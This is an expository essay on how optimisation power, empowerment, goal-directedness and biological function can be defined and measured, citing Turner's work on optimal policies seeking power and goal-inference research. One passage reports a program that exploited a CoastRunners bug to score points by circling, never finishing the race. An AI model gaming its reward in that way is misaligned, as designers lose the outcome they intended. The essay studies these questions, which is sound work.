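Some places with high empowerment are useful. In a 10-by-10 maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that ten-step empowerment was roughly highest in the squares with the shortest average walk to all the others. These are good places to wait if you might have to go anywhere in the maze. Polani and other colleagues later had a controller seek states of high empowerment while driving a simulated pendulum. It swung the pendulum up and balanced it upright, a standard test for controllers, without any reward for doing so. An upright pendulum can fall either way, so small pushes lead to very different futures, while a hanging one mostly swings back.

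These results are good evidence that empowerment can lead an agent towards success without containing a criterion of success, but they don't show that success can be defined without one. In the pendulum test, the engineers counted upright as success. If they had wanted the pendulum to hang still, the same controller would have failed.

In their introduction to empowerment, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) defend it as a measure of preparedness. Preparedness is why most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. They suggest that preparedness is a stand-in for an organism's future success in surviving and reproducing, though they say the work so far isn't conclusive. They also say that empowerment measures an agent's ability to change its future, whether or not the agent uses that ability.

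Empowerment can be a poor stand-in for success because it can favour abilities that have no use. Klyubin and colleagues describe an animal that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash and see it. Selecting for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash had no use. The choice of sensor matters too, as the box example showed. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes the sensor as determining which parts of the future the agent seeks to control. Choosing a sensor means judging which outcomes are worth telling apart, which is a weaker judgement about what matters than ranking those outcomes from worst to best.

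### High empowerment without any success

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case in which empowerment is high although success is impossible. A person has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it, and a robot controls what the person's actions can affect.

In one arrangement, the robot blocks all four goals but lets the person flip seven switches that are irrelevant to the goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each of three steps, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, which gives 9 bits of empowerment. (Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories here, instead of only the final state.) In the other arrangement, the robot freezes the switches and lets the person reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none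 at all. That makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. Empowerment is far higher in the first arrangement, even though the person can't get anything they might want there.

According to the paper, the language model Claude did the mathematical derivations, but anyone can check this example by hand. Adding steps or useless switches can make the gap as large as we like.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) gives an inequality that helps explain what went wrong. It applies to a perfectly rational agent who makes a single choice, and it treats every outcome as a possible goal. Each outcome has a highest probability with which the agent could bring it about, and empowerment can't exceed the logarithm of the sum of these probabilities. High empowerment therefore guarantees that the agent could attain a good range of goals, provided that every outcome is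 a goal. The guarantee fails here because nobody has a goal about the positions of the seven switches.

Even when every outcome counts as a goal, the two kinds of measure can give different situations the highest score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each and ranked the states by empowerment and by a score based on attaining goals. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

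### Averaging over goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues (2021) asked whether capable AI systems with very different goals would all tend to keep their options open. Their measure, POWER, is roughly how well an agent in a given state could do on average across a range of goals.

A goal here is a *reward function* R, which gives every state a number. V*(s) is the largest total reward that an agent can expect starting from state s, if the reward at each further step counts only γ times as much as at the step before, for some γ between 0 and 1. D is a probability distribution over reward functions. Then

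POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average, over R drawn from D, of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change the reward for being there. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step.

Suppose an agent in state s has to move to one of k other states and stay there for ever. POWER is then the average reward of the best of those k states. If the states' rewards under D are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, POWER is k/(k + 1), which is 0.5 with one option, 0.67 with two and 0.75 with three.

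This calculation uses D, a distribution over criteria, in place of a single criterion. D sets how much weight each criterion gets, and different weights can reverse the ranking. Suppose every reward function in D gives each of three end states a value between 0 and 0.1, and gives a fourth a value between 0.9 and 1. An agent that can choose among the first three has a POWER of 0.075, while an agent that can reach only the fourth has a POWER of 0.95. POWER can meet Sen's objection in this way, but only because D specifies which options are dreadful.

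Turner and colleagues recognise that the ranking depends on D, and their main theorems don't rely on any one distribution. They take a distribution and consider every version of it made by shuffling which states get which rewards. Under certain symmetry conditions, a state with more options has higher POWER than one with fewer options in at least as many versions as it has lower POWER. For example, suppose one of four end states is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. If Ann can reach three of the end states and Bob only the fourth, Ann has more POWER in three of the four versions. The no-free-lunch theorems depend on the same kind of symmetry.

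The main criticism is that a majority among shuffled goals may be a poor guide to the goals that anyone has, because people's goals come from their biology and upbringing, and an AI system's would come from its training. If Ann wants the end state that only Bob can reach, it doesn't help her that most other goals would have suited her position better. Defenders can reply that an average is still useful when we don't know an agent's goals. That is true, but we then need a reason to think D describes our uncertainty well.

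POWER also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. An agent whose only option is to paint a door blue has a POWER of 0.5 with the even distribution. If we list three shades of blue as separate states with independent rewards, the figure rises to 0.75, even if the agent could always choose the shade. It stays at 0.5 only if D gives all three shades the same reward, which means deciding that the shade doesn't matter. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues accept a similar limitation in their own work, where the numbers depend on the set of candidate goals.

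### Having a capacity and exercising it

The philosopher David Hume claimed there is no real distinction between having a power and exercising it. Anthony Kenny, in *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975), and Peter Morriss, in *Power* (1987), argue that there is. Whisky, for example, has the power to intoxicate even while the bottle is shut. Kenny and Morriss also distinguish a power from its *vehicle*, the thing that gives rise to the power. The vehicle of whisky's power to intoxicate is the alcohol in it.

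Kenny argues that ability differs from possibility as well. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime, which proves that it was possible, but still lacks the ability to hit it. In another of his examples, someone can draw a card that is either red or black from a shuffled pack, but can't draw a red one on request, or a black one. Both colours are possible, but the person has no control over which one comes up, and so has 0 bits of empowerment over the colour, in the terms of Klyubin and colleagues.

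The ten-digit strings can show possibility, capacity and success coming apart:

| Process | Strings it could produce | Empowerment | Optimisation power if more ones are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who can set every digit and chooses all ones | 1,024 | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Engineer who can set every digit and chooses all zeros | 1,024 | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| Coin tosser who happens to get nine ones | 1,024 | 0 bits | 6.54 bits |
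| Broken printer that can only print ones | 1 | 0 bits | 10 bits |

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that empowerment depends on the agent's state, surroundings and available actions, not on how the agent behaves, so the two engineers have the same empowerment. Both columns use bits, but 10 bits of empowerment means a choice among 1,024 outcomes, while 10 bits of optimisation power means an outcome in the best 1/1,024 of the space.

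Researchers have also tried to bring empowerment closer to what agents do in practice. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes between the control an environment allows in principle, the control the agent believes it has, and what the agent can actually do. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) studies a version for agents that react to events instead of fixing a whole sequence of actions in advance. These are better measures of capacity, but an agent can score highly on any of them and still do badly.

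Capacity can matter even when nobody uses it. Morriss points out that we need to know what people could have done to hold them responsible. We blame a lifeguard who could have saved a swimmer and didn't, but not a bystander who couldn't swim. The swimmer drowned in both cases, so a score based on outcomes alone would be the same for the lifeguard and the bystander.

These measures give Nesov some support, since people can measure unrealised possibilities and have good reasons to care about them. But they don't fit his example very well. Natural selection doesn't choose among options or take actions, so its one-in-a-billion chance of producing flight isn't an ability in Kenny's sense. It is more like the darts player's chance of hitting the bullseye, although selection may have improved the odds enormously. Where the measures apply, they measure what an agent could achieve if it tried, so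 they don't answer Cyan's question about success.

Possibilities can still count towards optimisation power if we use one of these measures as the criterion. Salge and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that natural selection tends to increase the empowerment of organisms. Suppose we rank simple organisms by empowerment. Each has ten independent switches for affecting its surroundings, and a string of ten digits records which switches work, with 1 for a working switch. An organism with nine working switches can bring about 2⁹ different results, so it has 9 bits of empowerment. If the baseline is ten coin tosses, the process that produced the organism scores 6.54 bits of optimisation power, like any process that achieves nine ones. The organism's unused possibilities contribute to that score because we chose to rank organisms by how much they can do. Ranking them by number of offspring could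 give a very different result, since tapeworms, for example, have no eyes or gut but produce enormous numbers of eggs.

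## Where the criterion of success can come from

The formula for optimisation power does not determine whether to rank tapeworms by their abilities or by how many eggs they produce, so the criterion of success has to come from elsewhere. An engineer can write it down before starting work. Where nobody has done so, we can try to infer it from how a process behaves or from the states it keeps returning to. For living things, natural selection may also provide a criterion.

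### Stated in advance

An engineering specification is the easiest case. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020), an essay on what makes something an optimising process, gives the example of a nail factory, which we might judge by how fast it makes nails relative to the cost of its materials. Once the owner has chosen that measure, we can rank every possible factory and count those at least as good as the present one. The owner chose the measure before seeing the result, so it can't have been chosen to fit the result.

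A stated criterion doesn't have to be an aim of the process we are scoring. A farmer can score the weather by how well it waters the wheat. A high score means the weather was unusually good for wheat, but it doesn't show that anyone steered the weather.

Specifications often leave the ordering of designs incomplete. Suppose a bicycle frame should be light and strong. If one frame is lighter and another is stronger, we can't say which is better until someone decides how many grams a given gain in strength is worth. Until then, we also can't count the frames that are at least as good as either one. The designer could instead set pass marks for weight and strength, but then a superb frame ties with one that only just passes.

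A specification can also be complete and wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It found a bug that let it run up a high score by crashing round in circles, and it never finished the course. The program had hit a small target as measured by points, but it had failed because its designers wanted it to win the race. More care with the formula would not have revealed this failure.

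### Inferred from behaviour

Nobody wrote a specification for natural selection, or for most of what people do. The obvious alternative is to infer the criterion of success from behaviour. Hanson objected that this works only if we first narrow down the possible preferences, and Yudkowsky replied with a way to do so in the comments under *Optimization*. Most things that we usefully describe as optimisers keep the same preferences for longer than we watch them, and things of the same kind, such as humans, tend to have similar preferences. He thought that expecting stability was enough to get started even with aliens or evolution.

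According to *Measuring Optimization Power*, an observer uses up some of the evidence in concluding that there is an optimiser, some in working out what it wants, and some in estimating how good it is at getting it. The remaining evidence must then be easier to describe, or preferably to predict, with the optimiser than without it. If this gain is smaller than the evidence used up, the observer should drop the hypothesis.

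The random-looking string of 30 coin tosses fails this test because describing the target takes no fewer digits than listing the tosses. But suppose the next 30 tosses give exactly the same string, which has about a one in a billion chance with a fair coin. A description such as "this string, twice" now covers 60 tosses in little more than 30 digits, so the 60 tosses pass the test. The first 30 tosses score zero, since we used them to find the target, but the second 30 score 30 bits.

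That still doesn't show that anyone wanted the string. Yudkowsky's other example is a coin that always lands heads. Listing a hundred heads in a row takes 100 digits, and "the coin always comes up heads" is much shorter. "The coin always *wants* to come up heads" is slightly longer and adds no predictions, so we should leave "wants" out of the description. We should also leave it out when describing the repeated string, which could come from a machine that replays a recording.

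Yudkowsky therefore adds a second condition, that no description which leaves out optimisation is better. He expects the description in terms of optimisation to be better when we can disturb a system so that its next steps are hard to predict but its final outcome is still easy to predict. Suppose the coin sometimes lands tails, and each time a hand turns it over. If we put a box over the coin, the hand lifts the box. If we glue the coin down, the hand fetches a knife. A list of these manoeuvres would be endless, but "somebody wants that coin to show heads" covers them all. Daniel Dennett coined the term *intentional stance* for this way of predicting things by crediting them with beliefs and desires.

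### Preferences and mistakes

So far, the observer has assumed that the optimiser is fairly good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens without that assumption. They split behaviour into a reward function R, which represents what a person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's skill, laziness and bias. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

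Any reward function fits any behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. More observation won't help, because the problem remains even when Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer perfect knowledge of what the person would do in every situation.

Suppose a clerk must hand in a string of ten binary digits and always hands in 1111111110. Four criteria of success fit this behaviour equally well, but they give it very different scores.

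| Reading of the clerk | Criterion | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| Wants ones and is slightly careless | More ones are better | 6.54 bits |
| Wants zeros and nearly always picks the wrong digit | More zeros are better | 0.001 bits |
| Wants nothing and follows a routine | All strings tie | 0 bits |
| Wants exactly this string | Only this string is a success | 10 bits |

Preferring the simplest reading doesn't reliably identify what the clerk wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any reading that fits the behaviour lets us reconstruct it, so the reading's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The readings in the last two rows of the table come close to this minimum because each needs only the behaviour plus a short instruction, such as "reward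 whatever the clerk does". We can also turn any reading into its opposite by reversing both the wants and the planner, which takes hardly any extra code.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the reading most people would accept is longer than the minimum, because it has to specify human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to say how much of each bid was bias. They admit that this part of the argument is a conjecture. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, because in a language built for the purpose, the right answer could be the shortest program.

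Imputing a preference can't shorten anything for an observer who already knows everything the clerk would do, because that observer has nothing left to predict. Real observers have seen a few dozen actions, and for them "wants ones" may be a far shorter guide to the rest than a list. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves say that a reward function is usually much more compact than the behaviour it explains. But the reversed reading is as compact as the original and makes the same predictions. Yudkowsky's compression test can therefore show that the clerk's behaviour is organised around the number of ones, but not whether ones count as success or failure, which the ordering has to specify.

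People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. The assumption that people mostly know which digit they are writing would settle the clerk's case. Such assumptions vary, though. The paper cites a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In the comments under *Optimization*, Vladimir Nesov wrote that he had once thought a machine could find human values by looking for a simple utility function behind the facts, but had gradually come to think it would need some directions about humans first.

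### Measuring how goal-directed something is

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's idea by measuring how much better we can predict a system's choices if we suppose that it is pursuing a given utility function.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left end or the right end with equal probability. The mouse can smell which. To avoid assuming that the mouse is competent, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of competence at getting cheese, and at each level they choose the most random behaviour that achieves it. For a single decision, this gives

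probability of action d ∝ exp(β × expected utility of d)

where β is the level of competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes certain. They pick the β that best predicts the real mouse, and subtract the accuracy of a random guess:

goal-directedness = average of log(predicted probability of the mouse's action) − log(1 ⁄ number of actions)

A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 using the paper's natural logarithms, or 0.28 bits. The table compares this score with optimisation power, counting reaching the cheese as success and a random turn as the baseline.

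| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Goal-directedness | Average optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 0.8 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 0% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

This measure is an improvement because it gives a random mouse no credit for lucky turns. More strangely, the last row shows that a mouse that always runs away from the cheese counts as just as goal-directed towards cheese as one that always finds it, because both are equally predictable once we know that cheese matters to them. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed reading again. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could give worse-than-random behaviour a negative score, but that means deciding beforehand that getting cheese is the good direction.

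The measure also works without a known goal if we take the highest score over a class of utility functions. Hanson's objection then applies again, because a large enough class will contain a function that fits any behaviour. For example, every mouse that behaves in a fixed way is perfectly goal-directed towards performing its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues narrow down the preferences, as Hanson said something must, by allowing only goals about chosen variables that exclude the actions, such as where the cheese ends up. They mention penalising complicated goals as another possibility.

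An experiment in the paper shows that an inferred criterion can differ from the stated one. MacDermott and colleagues had a simulated agent cross a 4 by 10 grid to reach a goal area next to a cliff, and varied the length of that area from one to four squares. As the area grew, the agent's score for the real goal fell, because doing well became easier and so was weaker evidence of trying. When they instead searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those alone. An observer using this second method would have concluded that the agent had a narrower goal than its designers had set, and that it was optimising more strongly.

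Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think this sort of trouble is unavoidable. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and the mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. Some of their other examples are less convincing. In one, a mouse is in a grid without cheese, so wandering about is as good a way to get cheese as any other. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure gives zero for any goal the mouse can't affect.

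The tennis question, whether the player wants only to win or to win by a wide margin, matters more for optimisation power, because a wide win is a smaller target and scores more bits. We can often answer it by varying the circumstances. If the player relaxes once the win is secure, the margin probably didn't matter to them, but we can't learn this from the scores of matches that all went the same way.

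Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion about agency in general. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees seems to have that as its goal, and a rock seems to have the goal of rolling downhill. They argue that we need a further principle to dismiss these goals as meaningless, and that the choice of principle is arbitrary. "Arbitrary" is probably too strong. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but we have good reason to measure a car's speed relative to the road. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by how well they help us predict. That standard counts against attributing a goal to the broken thermostat, because the goal adds nothing to the prediction that it always outputs 20.

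Newer work tries to gather more evidence. Tom Everitt and others (2025) first estimate what an agent can do, then measure how much of that ability it uses on a task. This distinguishes a mouse that can't reach the cheese from one that doesn't want it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines controlled changes to an agent's surroundings with a search for signs of the goal inside the model. Looking inside the model could help with the reversed reading, because a planner that seeks ones and a planner that botches a search for zeros might work differently even if they always act alike. This work has not produced an agreed definition, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, still lists precise definitions of goals and beliefs among the things to be found.

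### Read off the dynamics

Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an *optimising system* without using preferences. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so if disturbed along the way. A building crew with a blueprint is an example. If somebody knocks down a few walls overnight, the crew rebuilds them, and the house still ends up matching the blueprint.

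We can define the target as where the system reliably goes, without asking what anybody wants. This is also better than choosing a target after the event, because it depends on many runs instead of one. Shaking a box of car parts produces a different heap of scrap each time, so no heap qualifies as a target. Billiard balls don't qualify for the same reason, according to Flint, since moving one ball slightly changes where they all stop. A rock that keeps its shape on a beach doesn't qualify either, because it stays in a state rather than returning to it.

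A ball in a valley passes the test easily. Wherever we place the ball, it rolls to the bottom, even if we push it on the way. Suppose we divide the valley into 1,024 equal squares and use a baseline that puts the ball in each square with equal probability. Reaching the lowest square is then worth 10 bits, as much as writing ten ones.

Many people will feel that something is wrong if a rolling ball can score 10 bits. Flint accepts that the ball is an optimising system, but a weak one, because few kinds of disturbance leave its destination unchanged. For example, if we turn the ball into a cube, it stays where it is. Adding a robot to get the ball to the bottom makes the system much more robust, since the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. The score would be 10 bits with or without the robot, so improbability doesn't measure the robustness that Flint uses to grade systems. *The ground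 of optimization* gives this as a main difference from Yudkowsky's approach.

Flint's definition gives no reason to call the bottom of the valley a success. *Defining optimization*, an introduction to attempts at such definitions, notes that most of them count anything falling into an attractor as optimisation, though people are usually interested in optimisation because it is unusual or impressive. If the ball's owner wanted it on the ridge, a valley that captured the ball more reliably would be worse for the owner.

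The definition also depends on how we describe the configurations. Flint's billiard balls never return to the same positions, but with friction they always stop. If a configuration includes the balls' speeds as well as their positions, "all at rest" is a tiny target that they reach from almost anywhere, even if they are nudged along the way. The basin can also be hard to identify, even for a program of a few lines. The essay's first example looks for the square root of two by stepping downhill on the function (x² − 2)². Most of the negative starting numbers close to zero take it to −1.414 instead, an equally good minimum, and any starting number beyond about 22 in either direction makes each step overshoot further than the last. Flint's claim that the program reaches the square root of two from any starting number is therefore wrong.

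An ecosystem is a harder case than a valley, because whether it counts as an optimising system depends on the details of the model. In the simplest mathematical model of hares and lynxes, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra devised in the 1920s, both populations rise and fall in an endless cycle. If a disease kills some of the hares, the populations move permanently to a different cycle. A satellite similarly stays in a different orbit after a push, and Flint denies that a satellite in orbit is an optimising system. If the modeller adds a limit on how many hares the land can feed, and the lynxes can still find enough to eat, both populations settle towards fixed values and return to them after a disturbance. This change is enough to make the ecosystem an optimising system, but it would be odd to say that limiting the hares' food had given the ecosystem a purpose.

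Ecosystems can have more than one resting state. A shallow lake may be clear, with plants on the bottom, or murky with algae, and each state tends to restore itself after a small disturbance. Both belong to the target set, and the dynamics give no basis for ranking clear water above murky. Fishermen and swimmers may rank them, but that criterion comes from people rather than from the lake's dynamics.

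Applying the definition requires knowing what would have happened from other starting points. To find out, we can restart a program or roll a ball a thousand times. But the history of life on Earth has happened only once, so we can't find its target set this way, although experiments with many separate populations of microbes can address smaller questions.

### Supplied by selection

Natural selection seems to provide its own criterion of success, because some variants reproduce more than others. We could rank variants by their reproductive success, or *fitness*, and count selection as successful when it produces fit ones.

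The classic objection is that "survival of the fittest" is a tautology. If the fittest are by definition those that survive and reproduce, the phrase means only that those that survive and reproduce do so, which is true whatever happens. A measure of optimisation based on this definition would fail, because whichever variant ended up common would rank first for having ended up common. The criterion would again be fitted to the outcome.

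Susan Mills and John Beatty answered the objection in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (1979). They define an organism's fitness as its *propensity* to leave offspring in a particular environment, not the number it actually leaves. An organism can be fit and die childless, just as salt is soluble even if it never gets wet. In their example, lightning kills one of two identical twins, and the other goes on to have children. Mills and Beatty hold that the twins were equally fit, even though the survivor left more offspring, because they had the same traits and stood in the same forest. They attribute the difference in offspring to luck.

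They give the propensity a number, the expected number of offspring:

fitness = 1 × (probability of leaving 1) + 2 × (probability of leaving 2) + 3 × (probability of leaving 3) + …

With this definition, "fitter variants tend to spread" can be false in any particular case, and it explains something when it is true. The definition also changes the scores. Suppose that ten-digit strings copy themselves, that strings with more ones have a higher propensity to do so, and that by bad luck the only survivors are copies of a string with four ones. If strings are ranked by number of survivors, that string comes first and scores 10 bits. If they are ranked by propensity, 848 of the 1,024 strings are at least as good, so it scores 0.27 bits.

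The reply works only if we can find out the propensities without looking at who won. Sometimes we can. In the RNA experiments that Lewontin describes, researchers could grow the mutant and the original in fresh mixtures, time how fast each doubled, and use the results to predict a competition. For an extinct animal known from a few fossils, our only evidence of its fitness may be that it was common. Explaining its success by its fitness is then still circular in practice, even though Mills and Beatty have removed the circularity from the definition.

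The propensity also needs a better formula than expected number of offspring. Suppose dry and wet years are equally common. Each individual of type A leaves one offspring in a dry year and an average of 3.2 in a wet one, while each individual of type B always leaves two. A has the higher expected number, 2.1 against 2. But over one dry year and one wet year A multiplies by 3.2 and B by 4, so B takes over in the long run. Long-run growth is therefore a better measure of fitness in this example. Beatty and Mills (by then Susan Finsen) accepted in 1989 that expected offspring alone can't define fitness.

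Even a perfect measure of fitness would rank variants only by how well they spread, and only in one environment. The RNA mutant, for example, had no advantage without the chemical. We also have to decide whether to rank stretches of DNA or whole animals, because DNA can spread well even when it stops some of its carriers from reproducing. Some house mice carry a stretch of DNA called the *t* haplotype, which males pass to around 90% of their offspring instead of the usual half. Mice with two copies of it often die as embryos or grow into sterile males.

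### What a heart is for

Biologists usually want a more specific criterion than fitness. For example, they say the function of the heart is to pump blood, and rank hearts by how well they pump. Philosophers disagree about what makes pumping the heart's function, rather than making a thumping noise, which hearts also do.

Larry Wright argued in *Functions* (1973) that the function of a thing is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they make a thumping sound, so the heart's function is to pump. This definition applies to tools as well as organs, but it is too broad. In Christopher Boorse's counterexample, a hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist who would otherwise have mended it. The leak is still there because it knocks out the scientist, so Wright's definition wrongly counts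 that effect as its function.

Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and Karen Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), require a history of selection among copies for something to have a function. On Neander's version, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it in the organism's ancestors. The heart's function is therefore to pump, because ancestral hearts lasted by pumping. The leaking hose has no ancestors, so it has no function in this sense.

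These *selected-effect* accounts offer something close to a criterion of success that no mind has chosen. They also allow for failure. A malformed heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping because of its ancestry, so we can say it does its job badly. We can't say that about a single heart using Flint's attractors or a count of survivors. The test isn't circular either. If pumping is the function of hearts, then selection favoured them for pumping by definition. But the definition doesn't determine how rare such good pumps are among possible arrangements of tissue, which is an open question with a numerical answer.

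On these accounts of function, if lightning struck a swamp and by chance assembled an exact duplicate of a living person, the duplicate's heart would pump normally but have no function, because the duplicate would have no ancestors. Most defenders accept this strange result. The first copy of any useful mutation would also have no function, which is more awkward for measuring optimisation, because selection first has something to act on when that copy appears.

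Evolutionary history can also leave the criterion vague. Frogs snap at flies, but also at small lead pellets that experimenters throw past them. Selection may have favoured the reflex for catching food or for catching small dark moving things, since the two nearly always went together in the frog's ancestral ponds. Millikan favours food, which makes snapping at a pellet a failure, while Neander counts it as a success because she favours small dark moving things. This is the same problem as in Rajcic and Søgaard's tennis example, except that we can't rerun the frog's evolution as we could rerun the matches.

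Robert Cummins, in *Functional Analysis* (1975), leaves history out. He starts with something a whole system can do and explains it by what the parts contribute. The heart's function is pumping if we are explaining how the body moves nutrients around, and making a noise if we are explaining how a doctor diagnoses a patient with a stethoscope. The account applies to the duplicate from the swamp and to a new mutation, because only their present abilities matter. But the analyst chooses which ability to explain, so the criterion is again one that somebody has stated. Biologists who measure functional information normally work this way when they decide which job a sequence has to do and how well. A selected effect is the better criterion for asking what *selection* achieved, where the history is known.

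### When better goes round in a circle

Selection sometimes doesn't provide an ordering, though all these sources assume that there is one to find. Some strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* make a toxin that kills ordinary strains. Making the toxin slows growth, so a resistant strain that doesn't make it outgrows the toxin makers. Resistance also slows growth, so the ordinary strain outgrows the resistant one, and the three can't be ranked by which beats which.

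Suppose we say that the only strains at least as good as a given strain are itself and the one that beats it. Then two of the three strains always qualify, and every strain scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. A population could keep switching to a strain that beats its current one, and its score would never rise. If we also count whatever beats a better strain as better, all three strains are at least as good as each other, and all score zero.

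People can choose in a circle and still have consistent preferences. A commenter under *Optimization* suggested that people's preferences do run in circles, and gave the example of a man who lives from day to day, longs for security, works hard to get it, finds it boring and goes back to the street. Another replied that the man makes each judgement in different circumstances, when he is richer or more worn out. A third imagined a jailer who offers a prisoner food, water or a book every few hours. A prisoner who takes them in turn isn't confused, because someone who has just had a drink wants water less. In both cases, we can recover a consistent ordering by including the person's situation in the outcome.

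We can do the same for the bacteria by ranking the strains within a fixed mixture of all three. If most of the mixture is the ordinary strain, the toxin makers may rank first. This ordering holds only while the mixture stays the same. The toxin makers' success changes the mixture, so scores from one week and the next can't go on the same scale.

Yudkowsky and Flint would describe the whole loop differently. Yudkowsky does not count going round a cycle of preferences as optimisation unless the states along the way are valuable in themselves. Flint's target set can be a loop, as long as the system returns to it after a disturbance. The two views are compatible if we score reaching the loop separately from going round it. Suppose there are 1,024 possible strains, and each of the three in the loop beats all the other 1,021. Reaching the loop from outside puts a population in the best 3/1,024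 of the space, which scores 8.4 bits, and going round it afterwards adds nothing to the score.

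## Choosing a baseline and calculating the score

Reaching the loop of three strains scored 8.4 bits only because the baseline made all 1,024 strains equally likely. A different baseline can give a completely different score for the same outcome and criterion.

The string with nine ones is a simple example. It scores 6.54 bits if fair coins set the digits. But suppose each digit would have been a one with probability 0.9 anyway. The probability of nine or more ones is then

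10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 + 0.9¹⁰ = 0.387 + 0.349 = 0.736

and −log₂ 0.736 is only 0.44 bits. Whoever produced the string did hardly better than the digits would have done by themselves.

### Counting every outcome equally

A baseline that gives every outcome the same probability works well for strings of a fixed length, but in most cases someone has to choose which outcomes to list. Suppose a programmer writes a short program that prints the human genome, and shorter programs count as better. We could compare it with all programs of up to one gigabyte or all programs of up to ten gigabytes. The programs at least as good as the programmer's are the same in both cases, but the second list is longer by a factor of about 2 to the power of 72 billion, so the same program scores about 72 billion bits higher.

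Lengthening the list of possible outcomes doesn't change the score if the share of good outcomes stays the same. *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007) gives the example of letter sequences used to report a fire at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. Any sequence that starts with FIREATMAINSTANDMAPLEST should bring the fire brigade, whatever letters follow. Adding letters at the end multiplies the numbers of good and bad sequences by the same factor, so the score for that opening stays the same.

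We could fix the genome example by giving long programs so little weight that those above a gigabyte hardly count. But then we would no longer be weighting outcomes equally, and we would need a reason for the weights.

### The world without the process

A more natural baseline is what would have happened otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a *default distribution*, which gives the probabilities of outcomes if we don't act, or if we take some default action. If a robot tidies a room that would otherwise have had one chance in 2,048 of being tidy, the robot scores 11 bits.

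The score depends on what we remove from the world to get the baseline. If the room's owner would have tidied it half the time, removing only the robot gives a score of 1 bit. Removing the owner as well gives 11 bits again. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky removes every optimisation process, which gives the larger figure. That baseline is good for testing whether anybody tidied the room, but to measure what the robot contributed, we should remove only the robot.

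Doing nothing and acting at random are also very different defaults. A parked car stays intact, but a car whose pedals and steering wheel move at random soon hits something. Suppose it stays intact for an hour once in 1,000 times. Someone who leaves the car parked for that hour then scores about 10 bits for keeping it intact if the baseline is random action, but zero if the baseline is inaction.

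One advantage of random action as a baseline is that it helps separate skill from physical strength. If we compare a paralysed person's choices with random signals from the brain, the paralysis doesn't count against them, because random signals wouldn't move their arm either.

For natural selection, a reasonable baseline is copying and mutation without selection. Suppose a parent string has eight ones, and copying flips each digit with probability 0.1. A copy then has nine or more ones with probability 0.086, so a copy with nine ones scores 3.55 bits. After 30 generations of copying without selection, each digit would be a one about half the time, whatever it was in the original parent. A descendant with nine ones would then score about 6.5 bits. So a score for something that evolved means little unless we know where the baseline starts and how long it runs.

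People often use a baseline of ordinary human ability without noticing. Yudkowsky points out that we give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to us, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard. He thinks this sense of how *impressive* a solution is depends on too many facts about humans to be the basic measure.

### Does the score depend on what the observer knows?

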